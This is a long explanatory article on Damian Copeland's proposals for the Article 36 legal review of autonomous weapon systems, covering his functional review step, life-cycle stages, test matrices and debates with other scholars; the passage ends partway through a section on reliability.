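# Damian Copeland on the legal review of autonomous weapons under Article 36

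## The duty to review new weapons, and why Copeland thinks the usual review falls short

Damian Copeland is an Australian military lawyer and scholar who studies how states should check whether new weapons are lawful before using them. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, limits which weapons armed forces may use and how they may use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the 1949 Geneva Conventions, requires states parties to determine whether a new weapon would break those limits. Lawyers call this a legal review or weapons review.

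Copeland studies the legal review of autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. His main claim is that the usual review cannot settle whether such a weapon is lawful. In a usual review, the lawyer examines the weapon and leaves the decision to fire to its operator. If the weapon takes over part of that decision, Copeland argues, the reviewer must also find out whether it can do so within the rules on targeting.

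### Career and writing

Copeland came to the question by reviewing weapons himself. He joined the Army Legal Corps in 2006. According to a student profile at the Australian National University (ANU), *Damian Copeland*, he then reviewed a range of new weapons for the Australian Defence Force as a lawyer in the Department of Defence. While working on his doctorate, which he received from ANU in 2023, he was also a part-time research fellow in the University of Queensland's Law and the Future of War group. His regular co-authors there were Rain Liivoja, a law professor, and Lauren Sanders, another Australian Army legal officer. The Australian government funded the group's research through the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, which also sponsored the development of autonomous technology.

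By March 2024 Copeland was a colonel and the Defence Force's Director of Operations and International Law. That October, the publisher of his book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) described him as responsible for conducting the force's Article 36 reviews. He has probably since left the directorship and now works through Article 36 Legal. In June 2025 the podcast Responsible Bytes listed Article 36 Legal's website as his. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a report on an expert meeting in Geneva, lists Article 36 Legal first among its authors' affiliations, followed by the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and the University of Queensland. A recent special issue of the Australian Army Journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military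 Domain*, includes an article by Copeland and gives a rank for another contributor but not for him.

Copeland's first work on the subject was *Legal review of new technology weapons* (2014), a book chapter on nanotechnology, cyber, space and directed-energy weapons. He worried that states had written most weapons law for conventional arms and that new technology might expose gaps in it. By 2016 he was focusing on autonomy, and he gave a conference paper that year listing nine questions about the review of autonomous weapons. In 2017 he and Luke Reynolds published an article on weapons with artificial intelligence. He and Sanders published six questions for a reviewing state in 2020 and an article on legal standards in 2021. In 2022 they worked with Liivoja to examine how far reviews can answer the concerns that autonomous weapons raise. Copeland's doctoral thesis and 2024 book set out the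 whole argument.

The central question of Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, is how states party to the Protocol can fulfil their Article 36 duty when a weapon is autonomous. He looked for the answer in existing law because states had debated autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) without agreeing that they needed new rules. He concluded that the traditional review is insufficient because reviewers do not consider in detail the rules that regulate the use of force.

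Sanders and Copeland (2020) state in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that their views are their own and not those of the Defence Force or the Australian government. Their 2021 article carries the same notice. *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, an episode of the Queensland group's podcast Law and the Future of War, introduced Copeland as a director of International Weapons Review, a legal practice that specialises in reviewing new weapons technology. He therefore has practical experience of these reviews and would gain professionally if states did more of them.

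### What Article 36 requires

The duty covers any new weapon, means or method of warfare. It applies during "study, development, acquisition or adoption", so it begins well before a weapon reaches the troops. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A method is a way of fighting. For each, the state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon may be lawful in open desert but unlawful in a crowded town, so a state that expects to use it in both must review both uses.

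The reviewer checks the weapon against the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds the reviewing state. Two states can therefore review the same weapon and properly reach different results. A state that has joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines must reject such a mine at once, while a state outside the treaty must assess it under other rules. The duty also applies in peacetime. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts it among the few rules of IHL that do.

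As a treaty rule, Article 36 binds only the parties to the Protocol. These include China and Russia, but several states with advanced weapons programmes, such as the United States, Israel and India, are not parties. Sanders and Copeland nonetheless hold that every state must review new weapons, because IHL requires every state to ensure that it uses weapons lawfully, and a state can hardly do so without checking them. This inference is reasonable, but the resulting duty is looser than the treaty's, because a general obligation to use weapons lawfully does not specify when the review must happen. Sanders and Copeland concede that it is less clear what triggers a review for states outside the Protocol. They argue on practical grounds that such a state should complete its review before it uses the weapon in armed conflict.

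Article 36 also does not say who should conduct the review, what evidence they need or how sure they must be. In his 2014 chapter, Copeland called the obligation self-regulatory and treated the lack of a prescribed method as one reason new technology is difficult to review. States also conduct their reviews internally. In *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021), a post on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog hosted at the US military academy at West Point, Sanders and Copeland wrote that where no international standard exists, each state must interpret its obligations and create its own standard. A state that sets too low a standard may face no consequence until something goes wrong. It may then owe compensation for unlawful deaths and destruction, and an international fact-finding commission, which the Protocol provides for but states have rarely used, could examine how it conducted the review.

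### The traditional review

A common pattern of review has developed despite this freedom. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, describes it in a guide for states, and Copeland sets it out as four steps in Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). He and Sanders illustrate the steps with a heavy machine gun.

The state first decides whether the item needs a review, under its own definition of a weapon, means or method of warfare. At this step the reviewer also identifies the item's normal or expected use, meaning the use the state intends, and then judges legality against that use. This limits the review, since almost any object can be used unlawfully. A machine gun, for example, is a weapon, and its expected use is firing at enemy forces.

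The reviewer then looks for specific prohibitions, which are treaty or customary rules that ban or restrict a particular type of weapon. No such rule bans heavy machine guns as a class, but the reviewer still needs to check the ammunition, because a gun that fired chemical rounds would fail this step.

Reviewers next apply general prohibitions, which cover every weapon, including types that no treaty mentions. One forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which means harm to combatants beyond what any military purpose requires. Another forbids weapons with indiscriminate effects, such as those that an attacker cannot aim at a specific military target. An ordinary machine gun firing ordinary rounds does not breach these prohibitions. Reviewers often need medical and technical advice to apply them, and Sanders and Copeland describe the judgement as both science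 and art.

In the final step the state applies national policy, which may restrict the weapon more tightly than the law does. Sanders and Copeland also include the Martens clause in this step. Under this long-standing principle, custom, humanity and the public conscience still protect civilians and combatants where no specific treaty rule applies.

The reviewer's final recommendation is that use of the weapon is lawful, lawful with restrictions, or unlawful. Some states review a weapon once, late in the purchase, and again only if someone modifies it. Sanders and Copeland accept that approach for traditional weapons.

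### What changes when the gun fires itself

None of the four steps normally covers the targeting rules, which govern how a force carries out an attack. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, and to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

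Reviewers sensibly leave these rules aside because whether an attack is proportionate depends on who is near the target at the time and what the attacker stands to gain, and nobody can know either when the state buys the weapon. The traditional review establishes that a weapon can be used lawfully. The commander and the operator are responsible for how it is actually used, and the reviewer presumes that they will obey the law. A lawful rifle, for example, remains lawful even if a soldier commits a crime by shooting a prisoner with it.

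When the heavy machine gun has a human gunner, its review ends after the four steps. The reviewer does not ask how the gunner will tell a fighter from a civilian, or whether he will hold fire when an enemy soldier surrenders or lies wounded. The armed force deals with those questions through training, orders and discipline, and the courts deal with failures.

Sanders and Copeland then suppose that the same gun becomes part of an AWS that defends itself autonomously. The barrel and ammunition are the same, and every earlier finding still stands, but the reviewer can no longer presume a gunner's judgement. The system's sensors and software must distinguish an approaching attacker from a lost civilian. They must also detect when an attacker has dropped his weapon and raised his hands, making him *hors de combat* (out of the fight) and now protected by law. Sanders and Copeland conclude that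 the reviewer must assess in detail the rules that the first review could ignore, including distinction, precautions, the protection of people *hors de combat* and the ban on denying quarter (refusing to spare those who surrender).

Sanders and Copeland expected the first autonomous weapon systems to be largely existing conventional weapons with new software. They cited armoured personnel carriers that the Australian Defence Force and the manufacturer BAE Systems were modifying to run with or without a crew. A state that adds autonomy to an old weapon may already hold a favourable review of it, but that review would not cover the new software.

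The wording of Article 36 supports Copeland here. A state must ask whether "this Protocol" would prohibit the weapon's use, and the Protocol contains the main targeting rules, in Articles 48, 51 and 57. Reviewers have left these rules out by habit and because they presume that the operator will obey the law. That presumption no longer applies once the operator has handed targeting over to a machine.

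A defender of the traditional review could reply that a person always bears the legal duties. Sanders and Copeland themselves say in Articles of War that machines have none. The officer who decides to switch the gun on, in a certain place and for a certain time, must take the same precautions as any other attacker. On this view, the reviewer should certify the gun as before and leave the officer to judge whether it suits the position.

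The officer has little information on which to judge. A commander knows roughly what a trained gunner can see and understand, but cannot tell by inspecting software how often it mistakes a shovel for a rifle at dusk. Someone has to measure that beforehand, and the law already obliges the state to examine the weapon at the review. Criminal responsibility may depend on the same information. Sanders and Copeland ask whether a commander who deploys an AWS, knowing that it cannot recognise civilians in that environment, could be guilty of wilful killing if civilians die. They leave the question open, but the answer depends on what the commander knew, and a commander without test results may know very little. The officer's duty remains, and the case for a wider review is that the officer cannot fulfil it without one. The case is weaker when people keep more of the work. If an operator confirms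 every target before the gun fires, most of the targeting judgement stays with a person, as the traditional review assumes.

A review at purchase may also miss later changes in how an autonomous weapon behaves. A machine gun works the same way ten years after its review, but a system that learns from data may change how it operates, and even one that does not learn may meet terrain or weather unlike anything in its tests.

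Copeland proposes adding a functional review step, in which the reviewer asks whether the system can perform each of its targeting functions in compliance with the targeting rules. He would also extend the review across the weapon's whole life, from design through acquisition to use in the field, in three stages he calls informative, determinative and governance.

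## Deciding what to review and when

An armed uncrewed vehicle may carry a gun, an engine, radios, cameras and software from several suppliers, and the reviewer must decide which of these to examine. Sanders and Copeland argue that the law does not require a review of every component. They direct the reviewer to the parts of the operating system that let the weapon act autonomously and that engage rules of IHL. The vehicle, the communications system and functions that harm nobody matter only to the extent that they enable or restrict autonomous operation.

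How much that leaves out depends on the design. If the gun fires only after an operator confirms the target by radio, the reviewer needs to know what happens when the radio fails. The vehicle can matter too. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. A reviewer who ignored how the vehicle moves would miss the conditions in which it misidentifies people.

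Buchan draws the boundary of a weapon system by asking whether a component is an integral element of the weapon. Applying this test, the Netherlands and Switzerland conclude that if a state installs a targeting sensor as part of a missile system, its review of the missile must cover the sensor. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming rocket to intercepting it. For most states, a component outside the weapon will probably need review anyway, as a means of warfare. The boundary matters more for the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare generally.

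### Software that recommends targets

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions that people then make. It does not fire weapons itself, so Article 36 covers it only if it counts as a means or method of warfare.

Buchan tests this on systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas from 2023. Lavender combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. In Buchan's account, human analysts check the recommendations and more senior intelligence officers make the final decision. He still classes both as means of warfare, because they help people identify enemy forces and structures and so directly affect Israel's offensive capability. He excludes software that maps battlefield terrain or helps aircraft and ships to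 navigate.

Buchan cites the 2022 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders in support. He also notes that Klaudia Klonowska reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She implies that such systems can be means of warfare, but argues that they must be reviewed because they are at least methods of warfare.

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, take a narrower view. They analyse a fictional case from a British defence toolkit, in which software uses battlefield data to recommend decisions to a commander. The commander orders an urgent strike, but the data or analysis on civilian movements are flawed and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. Sari and Evans conclude that the software is neither a means nor a method of attack, because no weapon needs it to work and the commander's decision comes between its output and the strike. They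 would call it a method of attack if forces struck the targets it nominated without a further decision. Their analysis concerns the duty to take precautions when choosing means and methods of attack, but they also apply the result to Article 36 and warn that some decision-support systems may escape mandatory review.

Buchan's test suits the purpose of Article 36 better, since an error in target selection can kill as many people as a faulty fuse. But it is harder to apply than his examples suggest. Navigation also affects offensive capability, because a bomber must find its target to attack it. In practice he separates software that handles information for targeting from software that does not, but the same product can be used for targeting and for other work. A mapping tool would come within the test if staff began using it to estimate how many civilians live near a target.

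The narrower test depends on how carefully people check what the software recommends. If analysts approve its targets without examining them, the human decision is only a formality. Sari and Evans accept that the line between supporting human judgement and replacing it is fluid, and they hold that the commander's duties are the same either way. A commander who relies on the software needs good reason to think that its output meets the duty to verify targets. Otherwise, staff must check the output themselves and lose much of the time it saved. A state that places such software outside Article 36 therefore still has to examine it in some other way.

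### Autonomous cyber tools

A reviewer may struggle to identify which part of a cyber tool does the harm. Copeland and Alec Tattersall, an Australian air force officer with experience of weapons reviews, address this problem in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). They confine the review of a tool's autonomy to the algorithms that undertake or enable "combat functionality", meaning everything a weapon does to apply violence. This includes searching for, identifying, selecting and prioritising targets, as well as the harmful act. Software that nominates targets performs several of these tasks, so the definition fits better with Buchan's view of decision support than with Sari and Evans's.

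Code may do harm by making another machine misbehave. Stuxnet, a worm that investigators discovered in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2010, damaged particular centrifuges by issuing a rather innocuous command that varied their speed. The worm spread, identified the industrial control systems it was looking for, determined whether to engage them and issued the commands, all autonomously. Tattersall and Copeland think the reviewer should consider all the autonomous elements integral to the attack. A program that erases a target's operating system may need review, even though nearly identical code that erases the cyber tool after its mission may not.

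Autonomy can also make it impossible to know in advance how a weapon will cause harm. A controlling algorithm may choose among several pieces of code, or rewrite them, after it enters the target network. Tattersall and Copeland propose focusing the review more on the predictable effect than on the mechanism, unless a specific rule prohibits that mechanism. For a tool that destroys files on an enemy's computers, the reviewer would examine how it spreads and whether the target's system is distinctive enough to keep civilian systems safe. If nobody can analyse how the tool spreads, the reviewer may recommend restrictions on its use.

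This makes it possible to review some opaque code, but only if the state can predict or limit its effects. Tattersall and Copeland treat that as a minimum and expect a state to limit or prohibit uses that a reviewer cannot properly analyse. The minimum is hardest to meet for code that adapts to each network it enters.

States generally build cyber tools in-house for one operation, which narrows the expected use and makes the review quicker. The tool is unlikely to send back data after its task, so evidence about its performance has to come from testing and training. Tattersall and Copeland think the tool will probably need a further review if the state wants to use it again in a different operation.

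### Three stages in a weapon's life

Copeland briefly sets out his three life-cycle stages in *A Functional Approach* (2024), a post in the Lieber Institute's Articles of War series on autonomous weapons.

In the informative stage, the state's lawyers tell the system's designers and developers what international law will require of it. With no finished weapon to test, they work from its intended tasks and likely surroundings. Sanders and Copeland suggest that these lawyers take part in state-sponsored research, for example through the US research agency DARPA. The lawyers would set out each relevant rule against the expected uses, environments and data, so that engineers know what the system must be able to do. A decision on legality comes later. An engineer who learns early that a gun must recognise surrender can choose suitable sensors and may avoid having to rebuild the system after production.

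Tattersall and Copeland add that the state may need to make reviewability a design requirement. If nobody can measure or explain what the code does, a later reviewer may have no basis for approving it. Copeland's book also includes an early self-assessment at this stage.

The determinative stage ends in a decision on legality before anyone uses the weapon in armed conflict. The legal reviewer works with technical and military specialists and applies both the traditional steps and the functional review step. The functional step may come first for a new system, or after the traditional steps for an existing weapon with added AI. The reviewer relies on technical and performance data, including results from realistic scenarios, and can approve, restrict or reject the weapon. Buchan suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist for the vehicle that is accurate only at low speed and in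 good weather.

The governance stage covers the weapon's time in service. Copeland says its purpose is to monitor whether the weapon remains lawful during armed conflict. For Sanders and Copeland, the level of review depends on the size of the change to the weapon. A field review could handle small operational changes by building on earlier reviews. More significant changes, such as adding machine learning or improving the weapon's ability to reason about context, may have to go to the strategic level of government. In his book, Copeland also provides for certifying a weapon for particular environments and operations, and for repeating the functional review. The result may be continued use, new restrictions or another full decision.

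Governance requires information from the field. A drone that returns to base can bring back its records, but a single-use cyber tool usually provides very little data, as does a munition that destroys itself on impact without first transmitting any. For such weapons, the state has to rely mainly on the first two stages and on what it can observe of the results.

### What a state can ask of industry

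The informative stage is straightforward when the state commissions the weapon, because the state's lawyers can reach the designers through the contract. But many companies now develop military AI with private money and look for government buyers afterwards. Sari and Evans cite reports that British defence start-ups attracted €243 million of private investment in the first seven months of 2025.

Sari and Evans conclude that Article 36, which binds states, does not apply when a company develops a weapon independently of government. Citing Copeland, they accept that the duty may apply when the state funds or sponsors the company's work. Otherwise, Britain's duty to review a privately developed strike drone begins when Britain decides to buy or adopt the drone. By then the design may be nearly finished. If the reviewer finds a serious problem, the Ministry of Defence must pay for a redesign,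 accept restrictions that make the drone less useful, or abandon it. Sari and Evans fear that high costs and urgent military need would increase the pressure to cut legal corners.

Buchan's reading of "study" involves the state somewhat earlier. In his view, the state studies a weapon as soon as it scrutinises the weapon to meet a national or international legal obligation, for example when a company applies for an export licence. He again cites Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders. But an export application normally concerns a product that already exists, so this reading does little to help the designers.

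The Ministry of Defence tells developers to get their own advice on the law that applies to their products. Sari and Evans argue that only the government can decide what its own obligations require and turn them into performance requirements. Most British AI companies are small, and many have no in-house lawyers. The legal team that conducts Britain's Article 36 reviews deals with existing defence suppliers but has no mandate to deal with the rest of industry. Sari and Evans propose giving the team more staff and money and making it a central source of practical advice. That would extend Copeland's informative stage to companies that do not yet have a government contract.

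A company's own review cannot replace the state's. Law and the Future of War raised the question of whether states can trust developers' reviews, and Buchan answers that they cannot. A seller may exaggerate a weapon's accuracy, and the buyer may plan to use the weapon with methods the seller never considered. The seller's test data can still serve as evidence if the buyer's reviewers have enough access to check how the seller produced them.

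### When a change calls for a new review

Buchan objects to reviewing AI weapons continuously. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, and he argues that an existing weapon becomes new only through a material change. If a force modifies its network-defence software to pursue attackers into their own networks, the software's function changes and the state must review it again. Making an AI drone smaller and lighter to save fuel does not change its function, so the first review stands. Buchan names the 2022 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders among the works that go further.

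Copeland and Buchan disagree less than they seem to. Buchan also holds that the duty begins with study and continues through development, acquisition and adoption, with a lighter review at the exploratory stage and a more intensive one during development. This is compatible with Copeland's informative and determinative stages. Only his governance stage, which follows adoption, extends beyond the four activities that Article 36 lists. Copeland is cautious about this extension, writing in the Lieber Institute post that states "may" expand their reviews in this way. Buchan argues that no new review is due while a weapon stays the same, and his is the better argument on the text of Article 36.

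His test is harder to apply when the weapon changes itself. Suppose a state approves a drone for attacking armoured vehicles, and the drone keeps learning from its camera footage. After some months it might begin to treat certain lorries as armoured vehicles, although no engineer has altered it. Buchan would presumably call that change material, and he recognises that systems which learn in service may develop unlawful behaviour. But a state can order a new review only if it notices the change, so it has to monitor the drone in any case. Sanders and Copeland call for ongoing review of such self-initiated changes.

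The first review of the drone's capacity to learn covers its later learning only if the reviewer could set limits on what the drone might learn and had evidence that it would stay within them. A defender of Buchan could then say that later learning is the weapon working as expected. Without such limits, the reviewer should have refused approval or required the state to switch off learning in service. With learning off, engineers could retrain the drone at base and release each tested update separately, which would give Buchan's test a definite change to assess.

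An unchanged weapon may also perform differently in new surroundings. A recognition system tested in open desert, for example, may perform badly in a town. Copeland would have the state certify it for the new environment. Buchan could reach much the same result through the conditions attached to the first review, because approval for the desert does not extend to the town. He also accepts that a state must review an unchanged weapon again when its legal obligations change, so even on his account a material change to the weapon is not the only trigger.

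Changes that soldiers make in the field leave little time for either approach. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks as military objectives. The force using the weapons needs to update their software, perhaps within hours. Under US Army policy, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and the Army's National Security Law Division must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough argue that this central office could not keep up with the pace of innovation in Ukraine.

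It is unclear whether the tyre update would count as a substantial change. The weapon is still meant to destroy tanks and its warhead has the same effect, which suggests that the original opinion stands. But the update changes which objects the software accepts as tanks, and a careless update might make it accept a farm vehicle carrying tyres. A reviewer following Copeland's functional approach would look at that risk first, because the rule of distinction governs the function of recognising targets. Buchan's test would give the same answer if "material" included any change that could affect how well the weapon performs such a function. That reading is sensible for autonomous weapons, though his examples do not settle the point.

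The speed of a review then depends on who may approve the update. McKee and Colclough propose that lawyers in the unit conduct preliminary reviews, or that headquarters approve a base system and let commanders and lawyers in the theatre of operations review modifications to it. They also suggest a streamlined central board that could fast-track urgent cases. The base-system option closely resembles Sanders and Copeland's division between field and strategic reviews.

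Buchan accepts that commanders can conduct reviews with their legal advisers, but doubts that they will always have the technical knowledge, or access to experts, that reviewing an AI system requires. A workable arrangement would therefore specify in advance which updates a field lawyer may approve and what test results the lawyer must see. The tyre update might qualify for field approval if engineers had tested it against civilian vehicles of similar shape. An update that added a new class of target, such as people on foot, would have to go back to headquarters.

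## Testing a weapon's targeting functions against the law

A lawyer can do little with a test result until someone has decided which legal rule it bears on and how well the weapon has to perform. Copeland's functional review step starts with those decisions. In his March 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, he suggests eight elements, which a state may adapt. For each targeting function, the reviewer should:

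1. identify the rules of IHL that govern it;
2. identify the standard of compliance it has to meet;
3. identify the operational context in which the weapon will perform it;
4. obtain technical, functional and performance data;
5. analyse the legal risk in each context;
6. determine how much human control legality requires;
7. confirm the lines of human responsibility;
8. identify problems of reliability, predictability and explainability that raise legal risk.

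### The rules and the standard

Sanders and Copeland want the reviewer to consider, as far as possible, every rule of IHL that bears directly or indirectly on the weapon's expected use. For parties to the Protocol, most of these rules are in its Parts III and IV. The reviewer works out what each component does and which rules apply to that task.

One function may contain several tasks. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a force selects targets in stages, narrowing a pool of candidates by applying operational, legal and other criteria. A reviewer who tests only the final choice could miss where an error begins. If an early stage wrongly labels a farmer as a fighter, later stages that only rank fighters by importance will not correct the mistake.

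Choosing the standard is harder, because IHL does not state how often a weapon may be wrong. Sanders and Copeland look for guidance in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. In 2020 they took from it a test of "reasonable belief" that a person or object is a lawful target. *Holding Autonomy to Account*, their 2021 post in Articles of War, also cites the case for a "reasonable military commander" test of whether an attack's harm to civilians was disproportionate. The first test belongs to the rule of distinction and the second to the rule of proportionality.

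The 2021 post also lists signs that the tribunal considered relevant: clothing, activity, age and gender for identifying civilians, and movement, shape, colour and speed for identifying civilian objects. Engineers can build sensors and software to detect these signs, and testers can measure how well the sensors and software work.

Reasonable belief is a standard for a person making a single decision on the information available. Software has no beliefs, and testers measure how often it errs over many trials. A soldier who reasonably mistakes a civilian for a fighter has met the standard, but the standard doesn't include an equivalent error rate for machines, so the reviewing state has to choose one.

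Sanders and Copeland ask in the 2021 post whether that choice should rest on human equivalence or on the machine's own behaviour or performance. They doubt that anyone can reliably establish whether a machine matches a person in the same situation, because armed conflict is so varied. They also expect a state to set several standards. Distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets would probably require a higher standard in a complex urban area than in a remote, uninhabited one. This makes sense, because the same error rate endangers more people where more civilians are present.

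A state could also hold a machine to a higher standard than reasonable belief. In 2020 Sanders and Copeland treated this as a matter of ethics and policy. A year later they wrote that a state may require it as a matter of both policy and law, though they called a higher standard for machines "fraught". One reason for a higher standard is that a software fault affects every copy of the weapon, whereas a soldier's bad judgement usually affects only his own decisions. Another is that an uncrewed weapon can often wait for a clearer view without risking a life. The argument against it is that a very high standard could exclude a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers who would otherwise do the job.

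A higher standard is easier to defend as policy than as law. Buchan stresses that Article 36 requires a legal assessment, not an ethical or policy one. Some lawyers would find a legal basis for a higher standard in the Martens clause by treating humanity and the public conscience as obligations in their own right. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this reading, and he uses the clause only to help interpret other rules. A state may still refuse a weapon that falls short of its own higher standard, but its reviewer should record that the reason was policy, not law.

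### The rule-and-condition matrix

In a 2024 post, Copeland calls for tests based on realistic scenarios that fit the weapon's normal or expected use and vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. Sanders and Copeland had already proposed organising the results in a matrix that pairs each legal rule with the conditions and data that affect whether the weapon can comply with it.

One line of the matrix might cover the task of distinguishing a civilian object from a military objective. It would record the data that the weapon needs to recognise and identify the target, the light, anything that obscures the view, the distance between sensor and object, and whether the terrain is open or complex, as in a town. Engineers can use the matrix as a specification while they design and train the system. Testers then fill in how the weapon performed, and the reviewer can see which tasks it can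 perform lawfully and under what conditions. If it falls short on a task, the state can fund more development, or restrict or prohibit that task. The reviewer should treat an empty space as a poor result until someone has run the tests.

Whether an attack is lawful can depend on facts that a sensor cannot detect. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who hears rustling and fires blindly into dense woodland, which is likely to be an indiscriminate attack. Another soldier does the same while crossing enemy territory, after learning from intelligence that the enemy is planning an attack from that woodland, and her attack is probably not indiscriminate. The sound, light and distance could be identical in both cases. A matrix for an autonomous weapon would therefore have to include what the force already knows, and the weapon would need access to that information.

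Proportionality is harder still to put into a matrix. After a trial, a tester can check whether an object was a tank, but there is no comparable answer to whether three civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a command post. The reviewer can test whether a system correctly estimates how many people are near the target, but that number is only one of the facts that go into the judgement.

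### Progressive tests and clean results

In their 2017 article *How to Avoid 'Summoning the Demon'*, Copeland and Luke Reynolds suggested a sequence for gathering the evidence. As Sanders and Copeland describe it, testers review the code, then run virtual trials, then physical ones, assessing each legal task in each scenario.

The early tests cost less and can expose a weakness before anyone fires the weapon. A code review could show, for example, that the software has no way to call off an attack if a target turns out to be civilian. It reveals less about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on learned numerical values that nobody can read like written instructions. Virtual trials can cover thousands of combinations of light, smoke and distance, but the results are only as accurate as the simulation. Physical trials check the simulation against real dust, glare and vibration. When a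 test exposes a limit, engineers can work on the problem and test again, or program the weapon to require a person's input for that decision.

Even a perfect test record leaves some uncertainty, which depends on the number of trials. The following illustrative calculation is not Copeland's. If a weapon misidentifies objects with a fixed probability *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate of about 3/*n*. The bound is about 1% after 300 error-free trials, and a state that wanted a bound of 0.1% would need about 3,000.

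The weapon's error rate may be well below the 1% bound, but 300 trials cannot show that. At a 1% error rate, the weapon would misidentify about ten of every 1,000 civilians it examined. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred trials without an error in clear air provide no evidence of how the weapon performs in smoke, and 300 passes over the same parked tank on one afternoon are hardly independent. With two levels of light, three of smoke, four distances and two kinds of terrain, the matrix would have 48 combinations for a single rule. Testing each of them 300 times would take 14,400 trials. A simulator could run that many, but the results would measure the weapon's performance only in simulation.

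### From a shortfall to a restriction

In the legal risk analysis, the reviewer compares the test results with how the state intends to use the weapon. Sanders and Copeland give the example of a drone that can distinguish a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air. When smoke or cloud obscures the object, the drone meets the same standard only from 30 metres.

Suppose this drone detects a vehicle through smoke at 150 metres. That is well within its range in clear air, but five times its range in smoke. Its detection may well be correct, but the evidence does not support an attack. The reviewer would not reject the drone for this. Sanders and Copeland would have the review recommend restrictions on this task, such as barring the drone from attacking an obscured object from more than 30 metres away.

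They add that the weapon needs a control mechanism to deal with such differences. If the drone applies the limit, it must recognise smoke and judge distance correctly, and testers must examine those abilities too. An operator who applies the limit needs to know the conditions at the target and have time to intervene. The drone may also be too vulnerable at 30 metres to be of much use in smoke, which is a reason for a commander not to send it but does not make it unlawful.

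The possible findings for an autonomous weapon are the same as for any other weapon (unlawful, lawful with restrictions, or lawful), but the reviewer has to examine each function in each condition to reach them. "Lawful with restrictions" will probably be the most common finding. An unrestricted finding covers only the expected use, so approval for flights in clear air would not extend to flights in smoke.

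Some restrictions limit what the weapon may attack. Buchan, drawing on the 2022 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, says that using an autonomous incendiary weapon against people would breach the rule on unnecessary suffering, so the reviewer should permit attacks only on structures or vehicles where nobody is present. The weapon or its operator must then establish that nobody is there, which may be harder than recognising the vehicle.

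### Human control and responsibility

In Copeland's method, the reviewer works out how much human control each function needs to be lawful, and the answer can differ between functions. The drone might attack on its own in clear air but need an operator to identify anything it sees through smoke. This approach differs from the demand in treaty talks for human control over every such weapon. In Articles of War, Sanders and Copeland note that people still disagree about whether "meaningful human control" is a legal or a moral requirement. A state that adopts the phrase has to decide what level of control and intervention counts as meaningful.

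Proportionality gives the strongest reason to keep a person involved. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks targets to their homes, where an attack is likely to endanger other residents and neighbours. He would have the review warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm and require them to assess each attack carefully beforehand. They would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or using a less destructive munition. People already decide whether to strike when using this system. If a weapon made that decision itself, the reviewer would need evidence that it could carry out the same assessment, or would have to return that part of the decision to a person.

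The case for including lines of responsibility in a legal review is less obvious. Article 36 requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use, which does not normally depend on who would stand trial afterwards. Copeland's book, *A Functional Approach*, treats this as a question of how to interpret the article and includes responsibility among his eight elements.

The reviewer should find out what records the weapon keeps, because states must investigate suspected breaches of international humanitarian law and an error may be hard to trace. Different people may design, program, train, test and deploy the system, and an error could come from any of them or from several together. Sanders and Copeland point out that some of these people may not know how or when a force will use their work. They also ask whether the records must be good enough for a criminal investigation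 or need only show who set the weapon's behaviour in motion. The reviewer can demand better records before the state buys the weapon, while engineers can still add them. Poor records do not by themselves make an attack unlawful, so they justify a condition on approval more readily than a finding that the weapon is unlawful.

### When good test results mislead

Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs, predictability is how well people can foresee its behaviour, and explainability is how well they can find out why it behaved as it did. Copeland asks the reviewer to identify problems with any of these that raise legal risk. Buchan describes several ways these problems can make good test results misleading.

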